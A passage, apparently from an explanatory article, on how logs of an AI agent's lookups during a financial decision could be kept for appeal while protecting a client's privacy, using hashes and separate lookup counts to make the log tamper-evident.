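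Personal data is a harder problem, because a full log would include the name of Mei's client and many details of the client's finances. Keeping the log for longer gives hackers more to steal. When a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, OpenAI objected that this violated the users' privacy.

The companies could reduce the risk by keeping the full log only at the bank, which already has Mei's statements. On the day of each decision, the bank could send the appeal body a hash, a short code computed from the log. The hash wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but if anyone edited the log later, it would no longer match the hash. To discourage the bank from leaving entries out before computing the hash, the vendor could separately count the agent's lookups, without storing their contents, and the reviewer could compare that count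 with the log.
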